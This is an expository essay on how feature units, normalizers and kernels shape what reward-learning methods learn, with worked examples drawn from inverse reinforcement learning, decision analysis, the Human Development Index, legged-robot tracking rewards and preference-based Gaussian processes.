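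Larsson and Wallin make a similar point about mixing yes-or-no features with continuous ones, writing that "the choice of normalization equips our model with a belief" about how to penalize them relative to each other. One common setup is a lasso with a standardized continuous feature and an unscaled yes-or-no feature that is "yes" half the time. The penalty then treats a switch from "no" to "yes" as comparable to a change of four standard deviations in the continuous feature. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations themselves, and recommend basing the number on knowledge of the problem where possible.

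### A performance guarantee that depends on scale

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an early method that guarantees good behavior but not correct weights. It describes a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by its feature expectations, which are the average totals of each feature the policy accumulates, with later steps counting less. Under a linear reward, the policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value differs from the expert's by at most ε times the length of the true weight vector. The paper assumes that features lie between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the vector's length is at most 1 and the policy loses at most ε.

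To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies. In each round, it searches all weight vectors of length at most 1 for the one under which the expert beats every candidate by the widest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. The algorithm stops when the margin falls to ε, at which point some mixture of the candidates is close enough to the expert.

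In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, some of which involved hitting other cars, and the algorithm imitated all five. In the careful style, the researcher and the learned policy almost never hit other cars, but the weight on collisions was only 2.4 times as large as the weight on driving in the right lane. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so this ratio is not evidence of how much the driver cared about collisions relative to lanes.

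Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that the guarantee for behavior holds only if the learner's scale matches the true one. Their counterexample has two features with equal weights. A policy matches the expert's total c on the second feature, but on the first, where the expert's total is zero, it falls short by ε. Now suppose that the true reward multiplies the features by λ₁ and λ₂, while the learner still measures distance in the old units. The policy's value as a fraction of the expert's is

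1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·(ε/c).

If c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the policy achieves 99% of the expert's value when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. Its value is zero when λ₁ is 100 times λ₂, and −9 times the expert's when λ₁ is 1,000 times λ₂. Features between 0 and 1 can't have negative totals, but the arithmetic is the same if the first feature measures something undesirable, such as collisions, and the policy's total is ε higher than the expert's.

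The counterexample is consistent with the theorem, because the rescaled weights violate the theorem's assumption about their size. Dividing the whole reward by a large enough constant restores the assumption, and the policy again loses at most ε. But the division also shrinks the expert's value, possibly below ε. The guarantee is useful only if the features that matter most have not become numerically small.

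Neu and Szepesvári also compared algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid with five essentially random features and ten expert trajectories of 100 steps. The error is the squared difference between the learned action probabilities and the expert's. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng's method | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 (0.148) | 0.001 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.001) |
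| Linearly transformed | 0.070 (0.023) | 0.026 (0.024) | 0 (0) |
| With added noise | 0.247 (0.301) | 0.138 (0.343) | 0.016 (0.017) |

The middle row is the relevant one for scale, since the bottom row concerns wrong features, but its transformation was a random matrix that mixed the features as well as rescaling them. The error of Abbeel and Ng's method rose by half, but this increase is small compared with the standard deviation on the original features, so it is weak evidence of sensitivity. The plain gradient's error rose more than twentyfold, although the method eventually converged to good solutions, as expected if the transformation mainly slows learning. The error measure also favors the gradient methods, which minimize it directly, while Abbeel and Ng's method aims to match the expert's value.

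A natural gradient gives the direction that reduces the error fastest per unit of change in the policy, rather than per unit of change in the stored weights as an ordinary gradient does. The policy has no feature units, so changing a feature's units doesn't affect the method. To compute the natural gradient, the algorithm multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of weights affects the policy. Rescaling a feature multiplies its gradient by d and contributes a factor of d to each of its rows and columns in G. These factors all cancel when the step is converted back to raw weights. *Incremental Gauss-Newton Descent for Machine Learning* gets a similar cancellation by dividing each step by the squared scale of the features. Both methods change only the optimizer's path, so a penalty on the stored weights would make the result depend on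 units again.

### When data override the prior

In ridge regression, the fraction of a coefficient that remains after shrinkage approaches 1 as observations accumulate, whatever the feature's scale, provided that the feature varies in the data and does not always move together with another one. Gelman and colleagues show both weak and strong effects of a prior in a series of regressions that use sex, race and income to predict Republican votes in US presidential elections from 1952 to 2000. In most years, adding a prior left the estimates almost unchanged. In 1964, however, none of the Black respondents supported the Republican, Barry Goldwater. A more negative coefficient for race always fitted better, so the best-fitting value was minus infinity, and the software's estimate depended on when it stopped. Adding a prior made the estimate finite, but the prior largely determined its size.

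Careful driving produces the same kind of data about crashes. Suppose a learner has 100 recorded choices between two trajectories that are equal except that one ends in a crash, and the driver always chose the safe one. With an L2 penalty of λ = 1/2, the learned reward depends heavily on the number used to represent a crash.

| Number that stands for a crash | Learned reward for a crash | Predicted chance of choosing the crash |
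|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 1 | −3.4 | 3.4% |
| 10 | −7.2 | 0.07% |

With the smallest number, the learner would need 10,000 crash-free choices to bring the predicted chance down to 3.4%. If none of the alternatives the learner considers includes a crash, even 10,000 choices don't help, because the probability of the data no longer depends on the crash weight and the penalty sets that weight to zero in any units. A designer can instead fix the weight by hand, as Huang and colleagues did.

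In inverse reinforcement learning, more than one reward can fit the same demonstrations, and crashes are an extreme case of this. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even infinitely many demonstrations would not remove the ambiguity, and that researchers often use a heuristic to select one reward. An L2 penalty can be that heuristic, in which case the choice of units affects which reward is selected, however much data is recorded. Other researchers add a different kind of information, such as demonstrations in several environments or explicit comparisons.

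Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for preferences between imagined trajectories, so the comparisons can cover events that nobody wants to record. Each trajectory is a list of feature totals that need not be physically possible. In a pandemic simulation, a question might compare a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. On a simulated insulin task, a language model answered such questions from a written description of the goals, and the learned reward's ranking of trajectories had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking. When a language model wrote a reward function directly from the same description, the correlation was 0.27. The method did worse than direct writing on one traffic task, and human users have yet to test it. It also still depends on scale, because a language model guesses the range of each feature and the method draws the imagined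 values uniformly from these ranges. The guesses therefore determine how large a difference in one feature is typically compared with a difference in another.

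## Normalizers: which range or population sets the unit

Ranges like the 30 m/s for speed and 6 m/s³ for jerk in the previous section usually come from a dataset. The exchange rate that a learner is biased toward when data are scarce therefore depends on which drivers were recorded, on which roads, and on the most extreme values in the recordings.

### Maximum, range and standard deviation

Suppose recorded speeds run from 10 to 40 m/s with a standard deviation of 6 m/s, and recorded jerks from 0 to 6 m/s³ with a standard deviation of 0.75 m/s³. The table lists the common normalizers. Its last column gives the exchange rate between speed and jerk when their stored weights are equal in size. An L2 penalty implies a prior centered on that same rate.

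| Normalizer | Formula | What counts as one unit | Speed that offsets 1 m/s³ of jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | x / max | The distance from zero to the largest recorded value | 40/6 = 6.7 m/s |
| Min-max scaling | (x − min) / (max − min) | The full recorded range | 30/6 = 5 m/s |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | One standard deviation | 6/0.75 = 8 m/s |
| Running z-score | The same, using the data so far | One standard deviation at that moment | Changes during training |

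This favored rate matters little when the data are rich. If the designer instead gives every normalized feature the same weight, the car uses that rate.

When a reward is a weighted sum of normalized features, the divisors affect the exchange rates between features, but the subtracted minimums or means do not. Subtracting them adds the same constant to the reward at every time step, which doesn't change the difference in total reward between trajectories of equal length. If the lengths differ, a positive constant favors longer trajectories and a negative one favors shorter ones.

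Running statistics shift as the system learns, because the system being trained also produces the data. If the car learns to drive more smoothly and the standard deviation of jerk falls from 0.75 to 0.5 m/s³ while that of speed stays the same, the favored rate rises from 8 to 12 m/s. Each remaining jolt now carries a larger penalty because the car has already removed most of the others. Freezing the statistics after an initial period prevents this.

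### One outlier

Suppose one driver in the dataset brakes hard for a dog, raising the largest recorded jerk from 6 to 12 m/s³. Under min-max scaling, the favored rate falls from 5 m/s to 30/12 = 2.5 m/s per unit of jerk, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

With equal weights, this can reverse a decision. In the first highway example, trajectory B was 3 m/s faster than A but had 1 m/s³ more jerk, so the car chooses A at a rate of 5 and B at a rate of 2.5. The effect can be larger when a penalty selects the weights. For the driver in the previous section whose choices determined only one combination of the two weights, the selected rate depends on the square of the ratio between the ranges, so it falls from 8.3 to 2.1 m/s.

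The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single reading. In a dataset of 1,000 readings with a mean jerk of 1 m/s³, the same event raises the standard deviation of jerk from 0.75 to 0.81 and lowers the favored rate from 8 to 7.4 m/s. But the standard deviation also depends on the mix of situations in the dataset, and for rare events this can matter more than an outlier.

Suppose a yes-or-no feature records whether a trajectory ends in a crash. Min-max scaling with equal weights makes one crash as bad as losing the full speed range, 30 m/s, however rare crashes are. With z-scores, the crash penalty depends on how often crashes occur in the recorded data. If 1% of the recorded trajectories end in a crash, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a crash amounts to 10 standard deviations and offsets 60 m/s of speed. If one in 10,000 does, a crash offsets 600 m/s. The car would therefore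 be more averse to crashes the safer the recorded drivers are.

### Swing weights

The stored weight on jerk has to double to keep the exchange rate at 5 m/s after the outlier. A learner with enough data makes this adjustment automatically. Decision analysts, who help people choose among options with several attributes, have long asked whether people make it too when they state the weights themselves.

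Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out an approach in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its scores on the attributes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give an example in which someone choosing an apartment values a rent cut from $300 to $280 as much as a commute cut from 15 to 5 miles. On scales from 0 to 100, the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter commute 50, so rent needs five times the weight of distance. If 15 and 5 miles were the worst and best commutes available, the shorter commute would be worth 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the person's preferences were the same.

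On a scale like this, the weight on rent has to measure how much going from the worst rent to the best matters compared with going from worst to best on another attribute, not how important rent is in general. Analysts call this a swing weight. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts ask only about importance.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for natural gas plants, then changed the range of one attribute and asked for the weights again. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account, but the 20 who followed the procedure did not adjust their weights appropriately. In a second experiment, with only two attributes of a car, the researchers doubled one range and asked directly whether the weights should change, and most people said they should not.

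Later experiments found that people adjust their weights to the range somewhat, but less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured this with an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Their average was 0.34, according to the survey by Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The amount of adjustment depends heavily on how the analyst asks for the weights. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range, while swing weights and answers to tradeoff questions did. Monat lists index values of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for tradeoff questions.

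People who don't adjust their weights when the list of options changes may already have a plausible range in mind, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest, and so see no reason to revise them. This is sensible as long as nobody multiplies those weights by scores from a different range. Monat shows what can happen otherwise, using three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on mileage, performance and style. When each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points because it costs $200 less than the most expensive, which gets 3.0 despite being best on everything else. Adjusting the weights for the ranges makes the most expensive car win.

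Monat proposes setting the ends of each scale from the buyer's experience or aspirations instead, for instance at $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, so that general importance weights fit the scale. For jerk, the ends might be a ride that a passenger finds perfectly smooth and one they would refuse to repeat. A dog in the road would not change these ends, but someone still has to choose which passenger sets them. Monat acknowledges that under-adjusted weights often leave the final choice unchanged. The error is most serious when an attribute has a high weight and the options hardly differ on it.

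### Normalizations that choose among equivalent rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, "normalization" can also mean adding a condition to select one reward when several fit the demonstrations, which is separate from choosing a unit. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) imposes a linear condition to exclude trivial solutions. Economists often fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, at zero in every state. Another common condition is that the rewards of all actions in a state add up to zero.

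*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) works out what such conditions select from. In the maximum-entropy model, take any reward r(s, a) for action a in state s, choose any bounded function c of the state, and form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ·E[c(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The new reward explains the behavior exactly as well as the old one. Whatever it adds on arrival in a state, it has already subtracted, after discounting, from the step that led there.

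The choice of normalizer can move a penalty from one state to another. Suppose a driver at a junction on a test track can turn onto a gravel road or drive straight on along a paved one. Driving on gravel has a reward of −1, and nothing else is penalized. The trip ends after either road, and there is no discounting. If a researcher requires "drive on" to have zero reward in every state, including on gravel, the learned reward must instead penalize turning at the junction by 1 to explain why the driver avoids the turn.

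On the test track, this makes no difference. Turning leads to gravel, so it lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, and both predict that the driver turns 27% of the time. The 2025 paper proves more generally that every reward in the set gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics (how actions lead to new states) and the discount factor stay the same. Even the logarithm of the observed action probabilities works as a reward for this purpose.

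If the car moves to a city where the turn leads to a paved street, the driver's own reward is the same for both streets, so it predicts turning 50% of the time. The normalized reward still predicts 27%, because it penalizes the turn itself. Anyone reading that reward would also conclude that the driver dislikes turning, when the driver actually dislikes gravel. The choice of condition therefore matters when the dynamics or discount factor change, and when interpreting the reward.

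Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this kind of move in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with closed test tracks and city streets as one motivating example. The obvious method is to estimate the reward in the old environment and then optimize it in the new one, but this carries over any estimation errors. They instead solve both problems together, which cancels the leading effect of one source of error, and they test the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment. With unlimited data, both methods arrive at the same normalized reward, so better estimation does not help if the condition is false, as it is for driving on gravel.

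With extra information, such as medical records that show the average outcome in each state under current treatment, a researcher can set the average reward to match those outcomes instead of assuming that some action is worth zero. Restricting the reward to a few features can also settle the question. A reward with a feature for gravel and none for turning cannot move the penalty to the junction, but the designer then relies on the feature list being right.

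The size of the reward needs a convention too. Hao and colleagues measure reward in units of the demonstrator's "temperature," which is how random that person's choices are. If two drivers have the same exchange rates but one has twice the temperature, that driver's learned reward is half as large. This is harmless if each driver has a separate car, but if they share one and a designer adds their rewards, the more erratic driver gets half as much influence.

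### Normalizing people instead of features

Economists and philosophers have debated how to put different people's utilities on one scale. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each person's utility so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add the results. They show that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the axioms in Arrow's theorem, a result on the impossibility of combining rankings fairly.

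The rule applies min-max scaling to people, so an extreme option has the same effect as an extreme jerk reading. Suppose two passengers, Ann and Ben, share a car. Ann gives the fast route 1 and the smooth route 0, and Ben gives them 0 and 1, so the routes tie. Then someone proposes a mountain road, which Ann scores at 0.5 and Ben at −1. Ben's range has doubled, so his rescaled scores are 0.5 for the fast route, 1 for the smooth one and 0 for the mountain road. The fast route now wins by 1.5 to 1, although neither passenger ranks the mountain road first. Taking the range over a fixed, broad set of options prevents such shifts, but the choice of that set affects how much influence each person has.

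Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, consider the same problem for people and for rival moral theories. They argue for dividing each utility by its standard deviation because this most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. The result differs most from range normalization for people who care about only a few things. Suppose there are 100 options. One person objects to a single option and is indifferent among the rest, while another likes half of them and dislikes the other half equally. Range normalization sets the gap between best and worst to 1 for both people. Variance normalization sets it to about 10 for the objector and 2 for the other person, which compensates the objector for having no stake in most choices.

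A standard deviation requires a rule for counting options. If ten nearly identical mountain roads count as ten options instead of one, everyone's standard deviation changes. The standard deviation of jerk changes in the same way when a designer adds more recordings from one kind of road.

The moral appeal of giving people equal influence does not carry over to normalizing features, because there is no comparable moral reason to give speed and jerk equal influence.

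### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for most countries, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Each gets a score from min-max scaling, with income entering as a logarithm. Until 2010 the index was the average of the three scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. To find how much annual income per person offsets a year of life expectancy, require that the index stay constant. The result is

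Y·ln(Y/Y_min) / (L − L_min),

where Y is income, L is life expectancy, and Y_min and L_min are the lower bounds. In a product, the upper bounds cancel and the lower bounds become decisive. As a country's income approaches the floor, the value of a year of life approaches zero.

The 2010 report set the income floor at $163, the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's in 2008. Ravallion (2011) calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that the index valued a year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by $0.52 per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years, or an income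 of $240 per person, to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez replied for the office that produces the index. Rodríguez argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not utility, so the ratios do not express the value of anyone's life. They are large because extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. The geometric mean was also chosen deliberately, to make a dimension count for more where a country is doing badly in it. Rodríguez added that the critics had offered no moral principle of their own.

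Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that a tradeoff is a ratio of marginal weights, whatever the index measures. The old formula's fault was the tradeoffs it allowed, so if tradeoffs were irrelevant, the office would have had no reason to object to it.

Ravallion has the stronger case on the numbers. The value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, while income was 460 times as high. The logarithm, which reflects the idea that income matters less to the rich, accounts for the factor of 460. The remaining factor of about 37 comes mostly from multiplying the scores and from where the income floor is set. Rodríguez can defend the multiplication on principle, but that principle does not determine the floor. With Zimbabwe's income at about $176, a floor of $100 would have raised the value of a year of life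 there from about $0.50 to $3.70.

Ravallion's proposed index allows imperfect substitution in a different way. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that this index has more sensible tradeoffs than the HDI but less sensible country rankings.

*Augmented Human Development* recounts that UNDP replaced the bounds in 2014, and the income floor is now $100. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain each bound. The life expectancy floor is 20 years because no country had a lower one in the 20th century, and the income floor is low because official statistics miss much of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves. For Benin, with an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, these bounds put an extra year of life expectancy at about $340. An income floor of $50 would raise that to about $400.

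## Kernels and response curves: how worth varies with a feature

A normalizer uses the same unit across a feature's whole range. A response curve, such as the logarithm of income in the HDI, makes a unit worth more in some parts of that range than in others. Roboticists often call these curves kernels, which is also the name for the similarity functions in Gaussian processes. Both often have the form exp(−distance²/width), but a response curve turns the distance between a measurement and a target into a reward, while a similarity kernel turns the distance between two cases into a measure of their similarity. A response curve therefore fixes the shape of the reward in advance. With a similarity kernel, the model learns that shape from data, and the kernel sets how much each judgment affects the estimated reward for similar cases.

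### Tracking rewards in legged robots

Engineers often train a walking robot in simulation by commanding a velocity and rewarding the robot for matching it. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot this way in under 20 minutes. Its reward was a sum of nine terms, which the researchers weighted by hand. The velocity term is exp(−e²/σ), where e is the error in m/s and σ is 0.25.

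That number is now widely used. It is the default in the *legged robot config* documentation for leggedgym-ex, a later code library. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses the same curve for every robot in a large computer-generated collection, *SSR* (2026) uses it for a humanoid, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for a four-legged robot that walks on two legs.

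*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), on a humanoid that imitates recorded motions, uses a wider curve, equivalent to exp(−e²) if every body part has the same velocity error e. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) does not square the error and uses exp(−e/0.75) for velocity on one of its robots.

| Velocity error (m/s) | exp(−e²/0.25) | exp(−e²) | exp(−e/0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
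| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

With σ = 0.25, a robot told to walk at 1.5 m/s gets almost nothing from this term whether it stands still or walks at 0.5 m/s. Cutting the error from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s adds 0.018 to the reward, while cutting it from 0.5 to zero adds 0.63, or 35 times as much. The two improvements would be worth the same under a penalty proportional to the error, and the first would be worth five times as much as the second under a penalty on the squared error. Changing the term's weight doesn't change these ratios, so whoever picks the curve also decides whether large or small errors deserve more effort.

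The curve also affects whether steady movement earns more reward. Suppose the command is 1 m/s. A robot that always walks at 0.5 m/s scores 0.37 per step. One that walks at the right speed half the time and stands still the other half averages 0.51, although its mean error is the same. The steady robot would score higher under a penalty on squared error.

Engineers usually justify the curve by its effect on training. leggedgym-ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* recommends exponential kernels for their smooth gradients, which is a good engineering reason but doesn't determine how wide the curve should be. Rudin and colleagues use the same 0.25 for turning, so an error of 0.5 m/s or 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second reduces the corresponding term to 0.37. If the designer measured turning in degrees and kept the 0.25, an error of 2 degrees per second would reduce the term to almost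 zero.

In effect, the width normalizes the error. In *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, the widths are 1 m/s for velocity, 10 cm for the position of five points on the body and 0.40 radians for orientation, and each term has a weight of 1. A 10 cm error in position therefore reduces the reward as much as a 1 m/s error in velocity.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) analyzes a problem at the top of the curve. Near the target, the loss is about e²/0.25, which has no slope at zero, so any incentive proportional to speed outweighs it at small speeds. If drifting forward makes balancing easier and so adds 0.8 units of reward per m/s, a robot told to stand still does best by drifting at about 0.1 m/s. Bora's simulated humanoid did creep forward whenever told to stand still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, with a weight of 1.5, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. These measurements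 come from one robot, but the argument holds for any curve that is flat at its target. Bora gives the width as 0.5, which the formula squares to get 0.25, so widths from different papers can be compared only together with their formulas.

The flat tail of the curve can also give a robot too little incentive to start moving. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a humanoid tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams, and that with the tracking reward alone it never crossed. With a command of 1 m/s and σ = 0.25, speeding up from rest to 0.1 m/s adds only about 0.02 to the reward, a small gain relative to the risk of a fall. Chen and colleagues added a bonus that the robot receives in full whenever its forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed, so it can also slow down at an obstacle without losing the bonus.

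### Gaussian-process rewards

A designer who doesn't want to commit to a curve can let people's comparisons determine its shape. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* does this with a Gaussian process. The designer supplies a few features and the kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ·|x − x′|²),

where x and x′ are the feature values of two trajectories and θ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Before anyone answers a question, the model assumes that the rewards of any set of trajectories follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, in which k is the correlation between two rewards. Trajectories with similar features therefore probably have similar rewards. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the method simply sets one trajectory's reward to zero.

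A person then compares pairs of trajectories, and the model again treats the answers as noisy. The algorithm finds the most probable reward values given the prior and the answers, and estimates its remaining uncertainty from how sharply the probability falls around those values. It predicts the reward of a new trajectory from its similarity to the ones already compared. For the next question, it selects a pair for which the model's prediction is uncertain but the person can probably answer with confidence.

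The parameter θ is usually written as 1/(2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. In *POLAR*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) present a software toolbox that gives each adjustable robot parameter its own length scale, which they describe as setting the expected "wiggliness" of the reward. They used early versions to fit a powered exoskeleton's gait to its wearer's comfort. Separate length scales normalize the features, because the kernel divides each feature difference by that feature's length scale before squaring it. With a single θ for all features, the choice of units again affects what the model learns.

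In a hypothetical case, the only feature is a car's cruising speed. A passenger prefers 25 m/s to 20 m/s, and 30 m/s to 25 m/s. Neither comparison includes 35 m/s. The table compares two length scales, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the answers and a prior standard deviation of 5 for the rewards.

| | Length scale 2 m/s | Length scale 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward at 20, 25 and 30 m/s | −2.3, 0, 2.3 | −1.6, 0, 1.6 |
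| Learned reward at 35 m/s | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Predicted chance of choosing 35 over 30 | 10% | 66% |

With the long length scale, the model extends the upward trend to 35 m/s. With the short one, the two answers barely affect the estimate at 35 m/s, so the reward there stays near the prior mean of zero. The model then predicts that the passenger will reject 35 m/s in favor of 30, because it treats an untested speed as average and has learned that 30 is better than average. With the long length scale, the learned reward also falls toward zero, but only after peaking near 35 m/s, whereas a linear reward would keep rising with speed.

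The mini-golf experiment in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* tested whether the extra flexibility helps. Ten people each assigned scores to eight targets, and a robot that knew neither the scores nor the targets' locations tried to learn which shots they liked. The reward had two features, the speed and the angle of the shot. After 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of answers to new questions, and the linear reward predicted 62%. On a 9-point scale, people rated the best shot under the learned reward 6.9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the linear reward. A Gaussian process trained on answers to random questions also predicted 62% of answers, though people rated its best shot 5.1, so both the kernel and the choice of questions mattered.

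The task favors the Gaussian process because a linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it cannot represent a favorite target in the middle. The researchers note that a linear reward could represent any ranking of the targets if it had more features, such as the distance to each target. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better.

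The researchers also used distance in feature space when scoring the simulations. Most random trajectories were uninteresting, such as a car that barely moves, so they built their test sets from trajectories at least a minimum distance apart. They warn that a test set with too many trajectories would consist mostly of uninteresting cases, which could make random questions seem as good as well-chosen ones.

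### Near-duplicate options

Similarity also matters when a learner interprets a choice. The maximum-entropy formula, which roboticists call the Boltzmann model, counts every available trajectory as a separate option. If one route passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, the model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two slight variations of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left to 25%, although the person still faces much the same choice.

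Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing by how crowded the options are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ),

where D(ξ) is the sum of the similarities between trajectory ξ and all available trajectories, including itself. If the three right-hand routes count as identical, each has a D of 3 and the left-hand route has a D of 1, so the probability of going left returns to 50%.

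The similarity function is again a bell-shaped kernel in feature space, and its width, called the bandwidth, determines which routes count as near-duplicates. Suppose the three right-hand routes are 1 unit apart and the left-hand route is 10 units away from each of them. With a bandwidth of 3, the probability of going left is 49%. It falls to 25% with a bandwidth of 0.1, because no two routes are similar, and also with a bandwidth of 100, because all four are nearly equally similar. LESS therefore differs from the Boltzmann model only when the bandwidth is small enough to separate the groups but large enough to treat the routes within each group as similar.

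Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When each side had one good route, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 people saw three good routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this group, LESS had predicted 47.5% and the Boltzmann model 23%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, this does not show that LESS is accurate, and participants also preferred one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. The researchers assumed for this test that the right-hand routes were full duplicates, so the result supports grouping similar options but not any particular bandwidth.

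The choice model affects what a robot learns from demonstrations. The Boltzmann model gives too little weight to a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because they all compete with it, and too much weight to one with few. In tests with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of simulated person, LESS recovered the true reward better than the Boltzmann model when people chose according to LESS, and worse when they chose according to the Boltzmann model.

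Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of possible paths, and the researchers varied the sample size. They drew ten samples of each size and checked whether the inferred preferences agreed. When people were protecting a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent, at least with the smallest samples. They suspect that the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann model's result, which makes it stable but not necessarily right. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

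Duplicates can also distort reward models for language models. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study a standard method that fits one Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from many people, with a penalty on large rewards. The method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers Y, X, Z, 30% rank them X, Z, Y, and 10% rank them Z, Y, X. Y beats X with 70% of people and Z with 60%, for an average of 65%. X beats Y with 30% and Z with 90%, for an average of 60%, so Y comes first. If someone adds a paraphrase of Z, X's average rises to 70% and Y's falls to 63%, so X comes first.

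Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the learned reward, and the method also did better in a small test with language models as judges. The proof assumes that nobody's reward changes much between answers that are close together, so it depends on a suitable measure of distance. They suggest using the distance between the texts' language-model vectors. But two medical answers that differ only in a decimal point could have similar vectors, even though a patient would value them very differently.

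### Fitting length scales to data

A designer can estimate the length scale from data, usually by computing how probable the recorded answers are under each candidate and keeping the one that makes them most probable. In the cruising-speed example, the passenger's two answers are about twice as probable with a length scale of 10 m/s as with 2 m/s, because a slowly varying reward is more likely to keep rising. Two answers are weak evidence, but a few dozen comparisons between pairs of speeds, some close together and some far apart, could largely settle how fast this passenger's preferences change between 20 and 30 m/s.

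The fitted value is less reliable outside that range. A standard kernel assumes that reward varies equally fast everywhere, and comparisons between safe speeds can't test that assumption. If a bend in the road becomes dangerous above 33 m/s, a model with a length scale of 10 m/s still predicts that the passenger prefers 35 m/s over 30 m/s.

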